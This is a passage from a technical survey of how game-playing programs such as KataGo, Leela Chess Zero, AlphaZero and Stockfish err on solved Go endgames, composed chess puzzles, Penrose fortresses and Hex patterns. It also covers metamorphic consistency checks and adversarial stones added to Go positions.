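Some of the strong network's errors are large. In the modified version of C.22, it gives its top move a prior 0.49 higher than that of the only winning move. In modified C.4 the difference is 0.34, although the position is much simpler. Haque and colleagues attribute the C.4 error to a bias toward captures.

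### Why a larger search can do worse

The weak network solved only about 60% of the original and modified problems with 102,400 visits, about as many as the strong network solved without search. A better network also usually helped more than a moderate search in Leela's chess endgames.

The strong network's success rate rose at first as the search grew, then began to fall. Husna and Müller conclude that in several endgames KataGo finds a correct move partly by chance, even with a large search. This may be because 102,400 visits cannot follow most lines to the end of a large endgame, if a full-board search needs hundreds of millions of positions to settle 20 undecided points. KataGo has to rely on the network's evaluations of unfinished positions, where an error of one point reverses the result. More visits average more of these evaluations, but if the network rates winning and losing moves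 about equally, small differences between the evaluations determine which move KataGo chooses.

Part of the decline may also be noise. With 22 problems in a set, one problem changes the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, and the results varied considerably between runs.

Husna and Müller followed two problems through searches of more than 200,000 visits. In the original C.3, KataGo never chose K1, the only winning move. At different search budgets it preferred J13, E5 or F11, all of which lose. J13 began with a high prior but soon fell behind. K1 improved for a while and then dropped again, and after 25,600 visits nearly all further visits went to F11.

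This failure comes mainly from the evaluations. KataGo gave K1 and the three losing moves win rates of roughly 30% to 34%, although White is certain to win after K1 and to lose after the others. A low prior does not explain the failure, though it might explain the Nim program's neglect of e7. The network gave K1 a prior of 10% and the three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%, so the search had ample opportunity to examine K1.

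In the modified version of C.11, KataGo switches from a winning move to a losing one as its search continues. The winning moves are G13, L4, P9 and Q17. KataGo initially favors losing moves, but at about 1,600 visits its evaluation of P9 improves and it begins to choose that move. With more visits, its evaluation of P9 falls again and it switches to C5, which loses. Another losing move, D11, has a higher win rate than C5, but KataGo still plays C5 because its choice also depends on the average value its search assigns to each move and on a cautious lower estimate of that value.

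KataGo's win rates in this problem are high for both winning and losing moves. An evaluator who looked only at P9 would have taken its high win rate as a sign that KataGo understood the position.

### Comparing winning moves with losing moves

For future work, Husna and Müller propose measuring win-rate errors separately for winning and losing moves. Win rates should be close to 1 for winning moves and close to 0 for losing moves. If a program gives both kinds similar win rates, it evaluates the position poorly, whichever move it chooses.

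In C.3, a win rate of 0.32 for every move would mean an error of 0.68 for K1 and 0.32 for each losing move. An average over all moves would hide the larger error, especially in a position with many losing moves. In C.11, by contrast, the errors are small for the winning moves and large for the losing moves.

The difference between the two groups matters most for choosing a move, as with the chess move Qg1, which Leela undervalued. Someone studying a game with KataGo also needs accurate win rates, and in C.3 the win rates would lead them to think that White was probably losing.

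### Keeping the score or playing the best local move

The solver provides two definitions of a best move. A *minimax-optimal* move preserves the best final score, which is the standard used in the results above. An *incentive-optimal* move also has the best incentive, meaning it gains at least as much locally as any alternative. Not every minimax-optimal move is incentive-optimal.

Suppose White is to move with three regions left. Two of them end at 1 if Black plays there and at 0 if White does. The third ends at 1 if Black plays there, but a move by White leaves a position that ends at 0 if Black plays next and at −1 if White does. The total is 1 wherever White starts, given correct play afterwards, so all three moves are minimax-optimal. The move in the third region has the best incentive. If one of the two small regions were already settled, that move would lead to a total of 0, while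 a move in the remaining small region would lead to 1, which is worse for White.

Husna and Müller applied both standards to positions where one incentive is at least as good as all the others. The table again gives the average number of correct moves.

| KataGo version | Perfect games (125), minimax-optimal | Perfect games, incentive-optimal | C.11 subsets (345), minimax-optimal | C.11 subsets, incentive-optimal |
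|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, no search | 96.8 | 70.8 | 328.8 | 190.0 |
| Weak, 100 visits | 106.2 | 89.2 | 333.8 | 235.0 |
| Strong, no search | 115.8 | 103.0 | 345.0 | 251.6 |
| Strong, 100 visits | 122.0 | 106.2 | 345.0 | 254.6 |

In the C.11 subsets, the strong network with 100 visits preserved the score every time but chose an incentive-optimal move in only 74% of positions. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo concentrates on finding any win and learns less about small differences between moves.

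KataGo's training does little to favor the move with the better incentive when two moves lead to the same result. KataGo also learns to predict the final score, but two minimax-optimal moves lead to the same score under perfect play. The lower figures are therefore not a count of mistakes, but they do suggest that KataGo has not learned the exact value of each region, which can make it lose when only one move wins.

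Positions where no single incentive is best would test the search harder, but Husna found only 8 in the perfect games and 26 in the C.11 subsets. At least one of the counts for the perfect games must be wrong, since 125 positions with a single best incentive and 8 without one make 133, but the set has only 126.

### Matches from won positions

To find out how much the mistakes matter, Husna and Müller had KataGo play White against the solver from positions that White should win. The solver simply played correctly, whereas attacks on KataGo steer it into positions where it has a known weakness. With the strong network, KataGo won 109 of 120 matches (90.8%) from the perfect games and all 333 from the C.11 subsets. The solver won every match as White. The paper gives KataGo's search budget as 500 visits, while the thesis and the slides give 100 for the same results.

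A success rate of 98.3% on single positions is consistent with losing 9% of matches. If errors were independent, five or six decisions of average difficulty per match would produce that loss rate. But the 11 losses may come from only a few distinct errors. Many of the starting positions are successive positions from the same game, so KataGo could lose several matches by making the same late mistake.

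Both networks failed on one position in the C.11 subsets at every search budget, but this had no effect on the match results because Black was to move and was already losing. In a match from one of these subsets, KataGo, playing Black, chose F16 instead of P9 and lost by 1.5 points instead of 0.5. F16 was not a mistake by the looser standard that Haque, Wei and Müller used in chess.

KataGo also lost some simple endgames as White, particularly those with several long corridors of similar value. Husna and Müller report that the network has not learned the correct relative values of moves there and often chooses a simple capture worth slightly less. They acknowledge that they had too few complex endgames and did not examine closely enough why KataGo misses the best incentives. They suggest building harder positions by following a narrow winning line from C.11, because removing regions tends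 to make the problem much easier.

### Newer networks and other solvers

Nobody appears to have published a retest of newer KataGo networks on these endgames. KataGo's training site dates the first network of the strong network's design to March 2023, and the first with improved policy outputs to that June. The improved networks require a later version of the program than the one Husna and Müller used. Larger networks followed in 2024, and networks based on transformers, the design behind most language models, in 2026. The results therefore describe KataGo as of early 2023, and its current error rate on these problems is unknown.

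Other researchers have since used exact solvers on *life-and-death problems*, where one player tries to save a group of stones and the other tries to capture it. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports solving 83 of 106 problems from a well-known book by the professional player Cho Chikun. The researchers tested their own program, not KataGo. In one problem, the program's network gave a prior of 0.24 to a slow winning move and 0.13 to a faster one, and one version of the solver ran about 300,000 simulations on the slower move.

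For two problems, the solvers found a second move that saves the group, although the book lists only one correct answer. The book marks one of these moves as a failure because it secures less territory, while the solvers check only whether the group survives. The book does not mention the other move. An evaluator using the book as an answer key would mark both moves wrong.

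## Composed positions: chess puzzles and Hex patterns

The Go endgames above came from a book of problems, and chess players have long composed problems too. A composer builds a position around one idea, which often goes against normal habits of play, such as giving up a piece when already behind. The solution serves as a reference answer. But composers and collectors choose these positions for their difficulty, so failure rates on them do not measure how often a program goes wrong in ordinary games.

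### Plaskett's puzzle

In 1970, the Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen devised an endgame in which White seems to be losing but can force checkmate. The English grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, and only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022) gave the puzzle to Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish. The original has a flaw that lets Black escape the mate, though White still wins, so they tested Leela on a corrected version.

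White starts with the knight check Nf6+. Two moves later, White gives a bishop check that lets Black capture the knight, although White is already behind in material. The mate is 29 plies deep, and Leela did not find it in 60 million simulations. The table gives Leela's outputs for six possible first moves.

| Move | Prior | Visit share | Win probability after search | Predicted plies left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
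| Nxe3 | 15.75% | 92.35% | 3.01% | 95.9 |
| d8, promoting to a queen | 13.33% | 1.27% | 5.02% | 73.8 |
| Bc2+ | 9.22% | 1.07% | 4.20% | 80.5 |
| Nf6+ (the winning move) | 7.40% | 0.36% | 4.86% | 63.7 |
| Kc6 | 7.23% | 2.39% | 5.44% | 79.3 |
| d8, promoting to a rook | 3.11% | 0.53% | 5.86% | 73.6 |

In the 2021 preprint, Maharaj and colleagues gave the visit shares as 92.5% for Nxe3 and 7.4% for Nf6+. The 7.4% matches the prior for Nf6+ and leaves almost no visits for the other moves, so it was probably a copying mistake.

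The prior for Nxe3 was only about twice that for Nf6+, but Nxe3 received more than 250 times as many visits. By the end of the search, Nf6+ had the higher win probability, and its exploration bonus was about 120 times as large. Both parts of the selection formula from the first section favored Nf6+, so the formula alone does not explain why the search kept visiting Nxe3.

Maharaj and colleagues point to Leela's forecast of how many plies the game will last, an output that AlphaZero lacked. When every move seems to lose, Leela favors moves that prolong the game, and the network predicted the longest game after Nxe3. Nxe3 may also have had a better Q value earlier in the search, which the final figures would not show.

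When the researchers gave Leela the first move, Nf6+, it found the mate after about 5.5 million nodes. In the full search, that move had received only about 216,000. Dividing the simulations in proportion to the priors would have given it 4.4 million, close to what Leela needed. The prior therefore explains less of the failure than the values after the sacrifice, which stayed low until the search reached the mate.

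Stockfish also started badly. In the original puzzle, at a nominal depth of 30 plies, it evaluated its top move for White at −3.62 pawns and did not rank Nf6+ in its top five. At depth 39 it had switched to Nf6+, which it evaluated at +5.44. In the corrected puzzle it found the forced mate by depth 40, after searching about 1.9 billion positions. Stockfish evaluates positions far faster than Leela. Based on the programs' speeds at a 2021 tournament, Leela had received 34 times as much computing power. But once both programs had the first move, Stockfish needed about 500 million nodes to find the mate, roughly 90 times as many as Leela.

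This single puzzle cannot show which of the two programs is better at solving puzzles in general. Maharaj and colleagues recommend testing both on a collection of composed endgames.

### Two quick corrections and a missed mate

Zhou and Riis tested a large Leela network on several chess positions. In one, White can sacrifice the queen on g8 and then mate with the knight on f7. The network's prior was 60.69% for playing the knight move immediately and 15.96% for the queen sacrifice, but its value was higher for the sacrifice (0.588) than for the knight move (−0.276). The search switched to the sacrifice after 11 nodes and found the mate after 15, in less than a millisecond.

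They built another position to imitate Nim. On the right side of the board, whoever moves first loses, so each player tries to make the other run out of moves on the left. The pawn moves there act like heaps of three and two counters, from which a player may take one or two at a time. White wins with c3–c4, which takes one counter from the heap of three. The network's prior was 20.7% for this move and 50.4% for the losing move a2–a4.

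Leela's value output was correct in this example, which Zhou and Riis present as evidence that Leela struggles with parity. The value was +0.806 after the winning move and −0.632 or lower after the other three leading moves, all of which lose. Only the prior was wrong, and the search corrected it within three nodes.

The position also doesn't imitate Nim exactly, so the heap calculation alone is not enough to solve it. The move a2–a4 takes both counters from the heap of two. In the Nim variant that would win too, because the opponent would have to take one or two of the remaining three counters and the player could take the rest. It fails on the chessboard because a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting square, and White's c-pawn has already moved.

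Leela's failure in the third position was more serious. White has a forced mate in five, starting with a move to c2, in a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish 12. Leela did not find the mate after more than a million nodes. Zhou and Riis describe the policy network as "blind" to such moves and classify the position as a blind spot. These are the network's outputs for its four most probable moves:

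| Move to | Prior | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a5 (check) | 35.9% | 0.29 |
| c2 (mate in five) | 16.5% | 0.27 |
| e2 | 10.3% | −0.005 |
| b3 | 4.7% | 0.06 |

The winning move has the second-highest prior and almost the highest value, so "blind" is a poor description of these numbers. Under the selection formula from the first section with c set to 1, a move with this prior and a Q value 0.02 below the favorite's would get about 8,000 of a million visits. A value of 0.27 is far too low for a forced mate, but Leela also gave Qg1 in the queen ending far too low a value and still found that win almost at once.

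The decisive error may lie deeper in the line. For example, if one of White's later mating moves has a tiny prior, the search may never try it. An evaluator could find the error by playing out the mating line and checking the prior and the values at each step. Zhou and Riis give these outputs only for the first move, so the position shows that the search failed but not which part of the program caused the failure.

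### A newer Leela network on puzzles from real games

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied a newer Leela network, a 15-layer transformer, using puzzles from Lichess games. They applied the network's final output step to each intermediate layer to see which move the network would prefer if its calculation stopped there.

Without search, the network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. In some of the puzzles it failed, an earlier layer had favored the right moves, but the last layers replaced them. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles of this kind. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the final prior favored a quiet move instead.

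The value estimate was right far more often. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it was higher after the correct move than after the move the prior favored, as in Zhou and Riis's mate in two. A search with the settings used in Leela's training gave the correct move 93.1% of the visits on average. If these positions had come up in self-play, training would therefore have pushed the prior towards the correct move.

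Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play overrides the right move. They altered the network's internal activity to put less weight on the opponent's threats, and the network then recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the collected puzzles. In the general set, the altered network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. This is good evidence that caution contributes to the error, though it does not identify the mechanism.

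The collection favors puzzles the network nearly solves, because Sandmann and colleagues kept only those in which it played the rest of the solution with confidence once given the first move. They did not test Plaskett's puzzle or the mate in five, so their results do not show whether a current Leela would solve either.

### Penrose's blocked positions

The physicist Roger Penrose proposed a chess position that people can recognize as a draw but that confuses programs. Black has far more material, but the blocked pawns prevent any progress. Chess players call this kind of defense a *fortress*. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) assembled 53 such positions, including many variations on two of Penrose's, and tested AlphaZero on them. They also made a "Challenge" set of 15 puzzles that take several moves to solve.

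A Challenge puzzle counts as solved only if the program finds every move. In the Penrose set, the program must instead search the position and evaluate it to within 0.25 of the correct value, on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. It can therefore fail a Penrose position while playing a good move.

Zahavy and colleagues plotted the prior, the network's value and the value after search for four positions:

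| Position | Correct result | Prior | Network's value | After search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose variation with two legal moves | Draw after either | About equal | White wins | Draw |
| Original Penrose position | Draw if the king moves to a white square, otherwise a loss | About equal | White wins | White loses |
| Challenge puzzle, first move | Draw only with Nxa2 | Favors Nxa2 | Draw after Nxa2, win after the others | Loss after every move |
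| Same puzzle, third move | Draw only with Kc1 | Low for every move shown | Win after every move | Chooses a wrong move |

In the first position, Black has three bishops and a knight more than White, yet the network predicted that White would win. The search corrected this to a draw. In the original Penrose position, the search changed the evaluation from a win to a loss, and both were wrong. In the Challenge puzzle, the prior favored the right first move and its value was accurate, but the network overrated all the alternatives. An evaluator who checked only the right move would have missed this, as with the winning move P9 in the Go problem C.11.

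### Training from the puzzle positions

Zahavy and colleagues then retrained AlphaZero, starting half of its self-play games from the puzzle positions without revealing the solutions. They report that its score rose from 11.76% to 76.47% on the Challenge set and from 3.64% to 96.23% on the Penrose set. The Challenge score rose to 94.11% when they started some games from later points in the Challenge solutions and had AlphaZero choose moves more randomly during training.

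The starting scores are doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, a plain agent that also searched a million simulations scores 28.89% and 40.88%. Its larger training setup might explain part of the difference, as might a stricter scoring threshold that Zahavy and colleagues mention for the Penrose set. But the starting scores also do not fit the stated sizes of the sets. The Challenge set has 15 puzzles, but 11.76% is 2 out of 17, and the Penrose set has 53 positions, but 3.64% is 2 out of 55. Even so, the retrained agent scores far higher than the plain agent with the larger setup.

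AlphaZero can learn to evaluate the kinds of blocked position it trains on, but this doesn't show that it has learned the general idea of a fortress. Zahavy and colleagues trained it on 36 positions from the Penrose set and held back 17 for testing. When they split the set at random, so that training included close relatives of the test positions, it got 15 of 17 right (88.24%). When they held back the original Penrose position and all its variations, it got only 2 of 17 right.

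Even the first result could come from a simple rule. The first eight positions in the published list are all draws, so an agent could do well on closely related positions by learning to predict a draw whenever the pawns have that pattern.

### A team of different players

Zahavy and colleagues also trained a team of ten AlphaZero players in one network, with an extra input that selects the player. Nine received a reward for placing their pieces differently from their teammates. On each puzzle, every player ran its own search, and a rule then chose one player's answer based on the search results. The table gives their scores with 100 million simulations per player, and Stockfish 15's with 20 minutes per move.

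| Set | Positions | Plain AlphaZero | Team, answer chosen by the rule | Team, any player right | Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 15 | 30.0% | 42.2% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Penrose | 53 | 45.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
| Hard Talkchess | 200 | 66.0% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| Lichess | 560 | 93.7% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.9% |

The "any player right" score is calculated by using the known solution to pick the successful player, so a program cannot pick this way on a new position. The score does show that the team often produced a correct answer that the rule did not choose. Zahavy and colleagues write that the team is stronger than the older Stockfish 8 on the three hardest sets. On the Challenge set, that is true only of the "any player right" score, because Stockfish 8 scored 46.7% and the rule scored 42.2%.

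Ten players also do ten times as much searching as one. A comparison on the Lichess puzzles tested whether these extra attempts explained the gain, and a varied team solved more puzzles than its best player did over repeated searches. Different training had therefore given the players different weaknesses, whereas repeated searches by one player use the same network and tend to repeat its errors.

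Stockfish had verified the solutions to the Lichess puzzles, which makes its near-perfect score on them less impressive. It scored little more than 50% on the Challenge and Penrose sets, so those positions were also hard for a program with a very different kind of search.

### Hex patterns with a forced reply

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges. Stones never move, and there are no draws. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested AlphaZero agents on a 9-by-9 board, using patterns that Hex players teach to beginners.

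The simplest pattern is the *bridge*, two stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and the stones connect. To test it, the researchers placed the pattern at a random position, connected it to the player's edges and gave the opponent a nearly complete chain. They then added random stones to make the position legal. When the opponent fills one cell of the bridge, the agent has to fill the other or lose.

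The Hex tests used 100 boards for each of nine patterns. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven of the patterns that help a player connect. The search began to pass the tests before the raw network did, as we would expect if the network learns its prior from the search.

Lovering and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect each pattern from the network's internal activity. These classifiers began to improve only after the agent's play had improved. This suggests that search found the right replies first and training then built the patterns into the network, although the timing does not prove it.

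Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass these tests without recognizing the particular pattern, because in every test the opponent is about to complete a winning chain and the agent could simply have learned to block it. The agent's search ran only 64 simulations, but a search needs few to discover a loss on the next move.

### When every move has a value near 1

The other two patterns concern moves to avoid. A *dead cell*, for example, cannot affect the result whichever player fills it. Even at the end of training, the agent filled dead cells in 25% of the tests. This suggests that it had not learned the pattern, but wasting a move may not have changed the result in those positions.

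In one position from self-play, Black had three bridges that together guaranteed a win, and the agent valued every possible move above 0.99. In 49 of 100 continuations, it took more moves than necessary to finish. AlphaZero's training rewards a slow win as much as a fast one, so its values were almost correct. They were *saturated*, meaning too close to the maximum to distinguish between the moves.

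The selection formula shows how this leads to delay. Suppose an immediate win has a Q value of 1.00 and a prior of 0.25, while a slower win has a Q value of 0.99 and a prior of 0.75. With c set to 1 and 64 simulations, the slower move gets about 47 visits and the immediate win about 17, because the Q values are so close that the search mostly follows the prior.

Delaying a win does no harm in Hex as long as the agent keeps its winning position, because the board eventually fills and there is no fifty-move rule. In their main tests, Lovering and colleagues gave the opponent a nearly complete chain so that delay would lose. Without that chain, the agent passed the tests less often because it took slower routes to victory. An evaluator who counted those slower moves as errors would underestimate what the agent had learned.

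### Whether such positions matter

One objection to composed positions is that programs are not trained to solve them. Zhou and Riis are not surprised that Leela struggles with problem chess, since it learns to win games from the normal starting position. A program could fail every puzzle in this section and still be a champion in their sense, never losing a game.

This is a good reason not to treat puzzle failures as evidence of weak play, but it is less persuasive when people use programs for analysis. Zahavy and colleagues point out that users ask chess programs about positions that good play would never reach, including those that follow mistakes. A user who asks about a fortress needs the right evaluation, however rare the position is.

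A score on one famous position is not enough to show that puzzles test understanding. A program might solve the position because it is familiar, or fail for reasons unrelated to the idea being tested. The Penrose experiment shows why new versions provide a better test. Its agent did well on positions closely related to those it trained on but badly on a different family. Placing the Hex patterns randomly also makes memorizing whole boards less likely to succeed.

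Some of these difficulties also arise in actual games. Zhou and Riis took their mate in five from one. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a fortress that Leela, using a transformer with 190 million parameters, built from a lost position in a tournament game against Stockfish. Stockfish evaluated one position from the game at +7 after searching 11 billion nodes, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A score of +3 corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%, but the game ended in a draw.

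## Positions with no known answer: do the evaluations agree with each other?

Nobody knows the correct result of most middlegame positions in chess or Go, and the programs play better than anyone who might check them. An evaluator can still catch errors by giving a program two positions that must have the same value. If a chess position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating the board 180 degrees gives every legal move an exact counterpart, so the result under perfect play stays the same. If a program evaluates one board as a win for the player to move and the other as a loss, at least one evaluation is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

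Software testers call this kind of consistency check *metamorphic testing* and use it on programs whose correct output they cannot determine. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses it to look for mistakes in chess programs that play far better than people.

### What a failed check proves

Suppose a program gives the values v₁ and v₂ to two positions that share an unknown true value V. The gap between the two values cannot exceed the sum of their errors:

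|v₁ − v₂| ≤ |v₁ − V| + |v₂ − V|.

At least one of the errors is therefore half the gap or more. If the program returns +0.4 for one board and −0.6 for the other, the gap is 1.0, so at least one value is wrong by 0.5 or more. The check does not show which one, and both may be wrong. If the true value is +1, a win for the player to move, the errors are 0.6 and 1.6.

Passing a check proves much less than failing one. A program that returned 0 for every position would be consistent but useless. A real program can also make the same mistake in both positions being compared. Leela Chess Zero missed the mate in Plaskett's puzzle and would probably miss it with the colors reversed too, so its two evaluations would agree. Fluri and colleagues warn that a program that passes simple checks may still have serious faults.

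### Four checks on Leela Chess Zero

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela with 400 simulations per position, using four checks:

- *Forced moves.* If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the expected result. The other player is then to move, so the new value should be the negative of the old one.
- *Recommended moves.* The evaluation should also stay about the same after Leela's own preferred move.
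- *Mirrored positions.* White and Black exchange setups, and the other player is to move.
- *Board symmetries.* A board without pawns or castling rights has seven equivalent versions, three by rotation and four by reflection.

The first three checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from a database of master games. Pawnless positions are rare there, so for the fourth check the researchers generated 200,000, each with eight pieces, one more than the largest complete endgame tables cover. They compared the evaluation of each position with those of its seven rotations and reflections and recorded the largest difference.

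The table gives the share of positions in which the two evaluations differed by more than each threshold, on Leela's scale from −1 to +1.

| Check | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetries | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
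| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Mirrored positions | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Large contradictions are rare but not hard to find in a sample of this size. About 180 of the generated boards had a gap above 0.5, as did about 120 of the positions in the recommended-move check.

The rows do not compare Leela's weaknesses fairly. The symmetry check records the largest of seven differences, which makes a high figure more likely, and its positions are artificial. The low figure for mirrored positions may be partly due to Leela's design. Programs of the AlphaZero type usually present the board to the network from the side of the player to move, so the network receives almost the same input for a position and its mirrored version. If Leela passes the check for this reason, the result does not show that it understands the position.

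The recommended-move check is also less strict than the others. Fluri and colleagues expect small differences, because a position one move closer to the end of the game is slightly less uncertain. A third possible explanation for a large difference is that both evaluations are right and the move is bad. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended Re8. Its estimate fell to 0% after that move, because Re8 lets White force mate. Perhaps Black was never doing so well, or perhaps another move would have kept the advantage. In either case, the check exposed a blunder without needing a solver or an opponent.

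### More search, and a hunt for failures

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different search budgets.

| Simulations | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | under 0.01% | 0% |
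| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% | 0% |

They describe this improvement as slow because increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 simulations, reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. That is true of the smaller gaps, but the largest ones disappeared, with none above 0.75 at 1,600 simulations or more.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures, so Fluri and colleagues also used an evolutionary search. They started with 1,000 random pawnless boards, kept those whose evaluation changed most when rotated by 180 degrees, and swapped or moved pieces to produce the next generation. With 1,600 simulations per position, rotation changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of the boards over three runs, compared with 0.05% of random boards. One run found a change above 1.0, which random sampling had not. These percentages measure how well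 the evolutionary search found failures, not how often Leela's evaluations are inconsistent, and many of the evolved boards are closely related.

### Stockfish and its mirror images

In the same year, Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues published *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, which mainly tested Stockfish. They used more than 40,000 positions and found noticeable deviations for every relation they tried, according to the summary in *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Most of the relations resembled those used on Leela. Another was that replacing a piece with a stronger one, such as a rook with a queen, should never make its owner's position worse, and Stockfish rarely violated it.

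Stockfish reports its evaluations in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. A difference of 100 centipawns matters a great deal in a balanced position and hardly at all in a winning one, so Méndez and colleagues counted a failure only if the two evaluations x and y exceeded both an absolute limit ε and a relative limit δ:

|x − y| > ε and |x − y| / (|x| + |y|) > δ.

With ε at 25 and δ at 0.25, evaluations of 50 and 150 fail the test because their relative difference is 100/200, or 0.5. Evaluations of 1,000 and 1,100 pass because theirs is 100/2,100, or about 0.05.

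Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, first repeated the original test with the same positions, Stockfish version and search depth (10 plies), and got very similar results. When the two sides exchanged setups, 30.93% of the evaluations failed with the tightest limits (ε = 10, δ = 0.05) and 10.48% with the loosest (ε = 100, δ = 0.5).

Martin and colleagues doubted that these figures were a good guide to Stockfish's behavior in normal use. The original positions included random ones, endgames and mate problems, and the chess players they interviewed, two of them grandmasters, all considered a search depth of 10 too low. One called 30 the minimum for serious preparation. The researchers therefore varied the conditions. The table shows how these changes affected the failure rate when the two sides exchange setups, averaged over the different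 limits.

| Change from the original test | Average change in the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Depth of 15 or 20 | up 6.9 points |
| Positions from real games only | almost none |
| Real games and depth 20 | down 7.7 points |
| Stockfish 16 instead of 15 | down 3.7 points |

Deeper search alone did not help. On the original positions, it increased the failures in this check and slightly reduced them in two others. Restricting the test to real games left the average unchanged, but with the loosest limits the failure rate fell from about 10% to about 1%. Stockfish became much more consistent only when the test combined real games with deeper search. On a separate set of 21,000 positions from Lichess games, searched to depth 20, mirroring the board left to right produced an average failure rate of 3.4%, and the rate was close to zero for differences of more than 30 centipawns.

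In a position from a Magnus Carlsen game, the consistency of Stockfish's evaluations depended on search depth. At depth 20, Stockfish put White ahead by 0.66 pawns. With the sides exchanged, the evaluation should have been −0.66, but it was −2.17, a decisive advantage for the other player. With the limits of 25 and 0.25, the two evaluations agreed at every depth from 12 to 19, disagreed at 20, 22 and 24, and agreed again from 25 to 30.

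Martin and colleagues conclude that every position has a depth beyond which such disagreements stop. They searched a sample of 200 realistic positions for 15 minutes each. The results support the claim for realistic positions but cannot establish it for every position, and a disagreement might still reappear at depths the search did not reach.

### The order of the moves

Reflecting the board changes the order in which Stockfish considers the legal moves, and Martin and colleagues traced many of the disagreements to this change. In a plain alpha-beta search, the order affects only the speed. But Stockfish also uses rules of thumb to decide which moves to give less attention, so a different order can lead it to examine different lines.

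To test this explanation, they altered Stockfish to consider matching moves in the same order on both boards. At depth 10, this eliminated 95.4% of the differences in random positions and 64.5% of those in Lichess positions when the sides exchanged setups. At depth 20, it eliminated only 10.0% and 4.9%, though it reduced about half of the differences to less than 0.4 pawns. Move order therefore explains the disagreements well in shallow searches but only partly in deeper ones. Some of the largest gaps at depth 20 arose because Stockfish had found a forced mate on one board but not yet on the other.

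According to the replication, this behavior is a feature of the search, not a bug. Forcing a consistent order would take extra time without making Stockfish stronger, so its developers have little reason to do it. Even so, at least one of the two evaluations of Carlsen's position at depth 20 was badly wrong, and a player who stopped the analysis there could have been misled. The replication shows that a failure rate is specific to a search depth and a set of positions, and should not be quoted as a general property of the program.

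### Go positions with pointless stones added

Adding useless stones to a Go position, like applying an exact symmetry, can produce a new position with the same answer. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added one or two such stones and looked for cases in which the program then played a losing move. In one position, Black can capture a large white group by playing at E1, and KataGo finds this move with 50 simulations. After the researchers added stones at B19 and P1, KataGo played E11 instead, which saved four of its own stones but let the white group live.

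A rotated chessboard has the same value by the rules of the game, but an extra stone in Go might matter, so Lan and colleagues had to check that it did not. They used a stronger player, which they call the examiner. This was KataGo with its 40-block network and 800 simulations. They accepted an altered position only if it met these conditions:

- The examiner's estimate of the winning chances changed by no more than 10 percentage points.
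- Each added stone was worth no more than a pass, within the same margin.
- The stones lay in territory that clearly belonged to one side.

To count as a losing move, the program's new move had to reduce the winning chances by at least 50 points, according to the examiner, and had to be bad in the original position too. The program's original move had to be good both before and after the change. Because the extra stones could also make the examiner misjudge the position, Lan and colleagues made it consider the best move from the original position.

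Three amateur players then reviewed 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and accepted the rest after more thought and discussion. They could recognize every new move as a losing mistake when the program had played without search, but could confirm only 70% when it had used search, because those mistakes were subtler. The evidence that the answer stayed the same therefore comes from a stronger program and human judgment, which is weaker than a solver's proof.

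### How often the extra stones worked

Lan and colleagues attacked four open-source Go programs on 99 recorded games. The table gives the share of games in which they found at least one altered position where the raw network chose a losing move.

| Program | One added stone | One or two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 70% | 92% |
| Leela Zero | 92% | 97% |
| ELF OpenGo | 93% | 97% |
| CGI | 87% | 96% |

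These success rates are the share of games in which the attack found at least one failure. Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average. Against KataGo, the attack ran the network about 128,000 times per game, so the network did not make the required mistake in the great majority of the positions tried. The results show that such errors exist in almost every game, but give little information about how likely one is in a position chosen at random.

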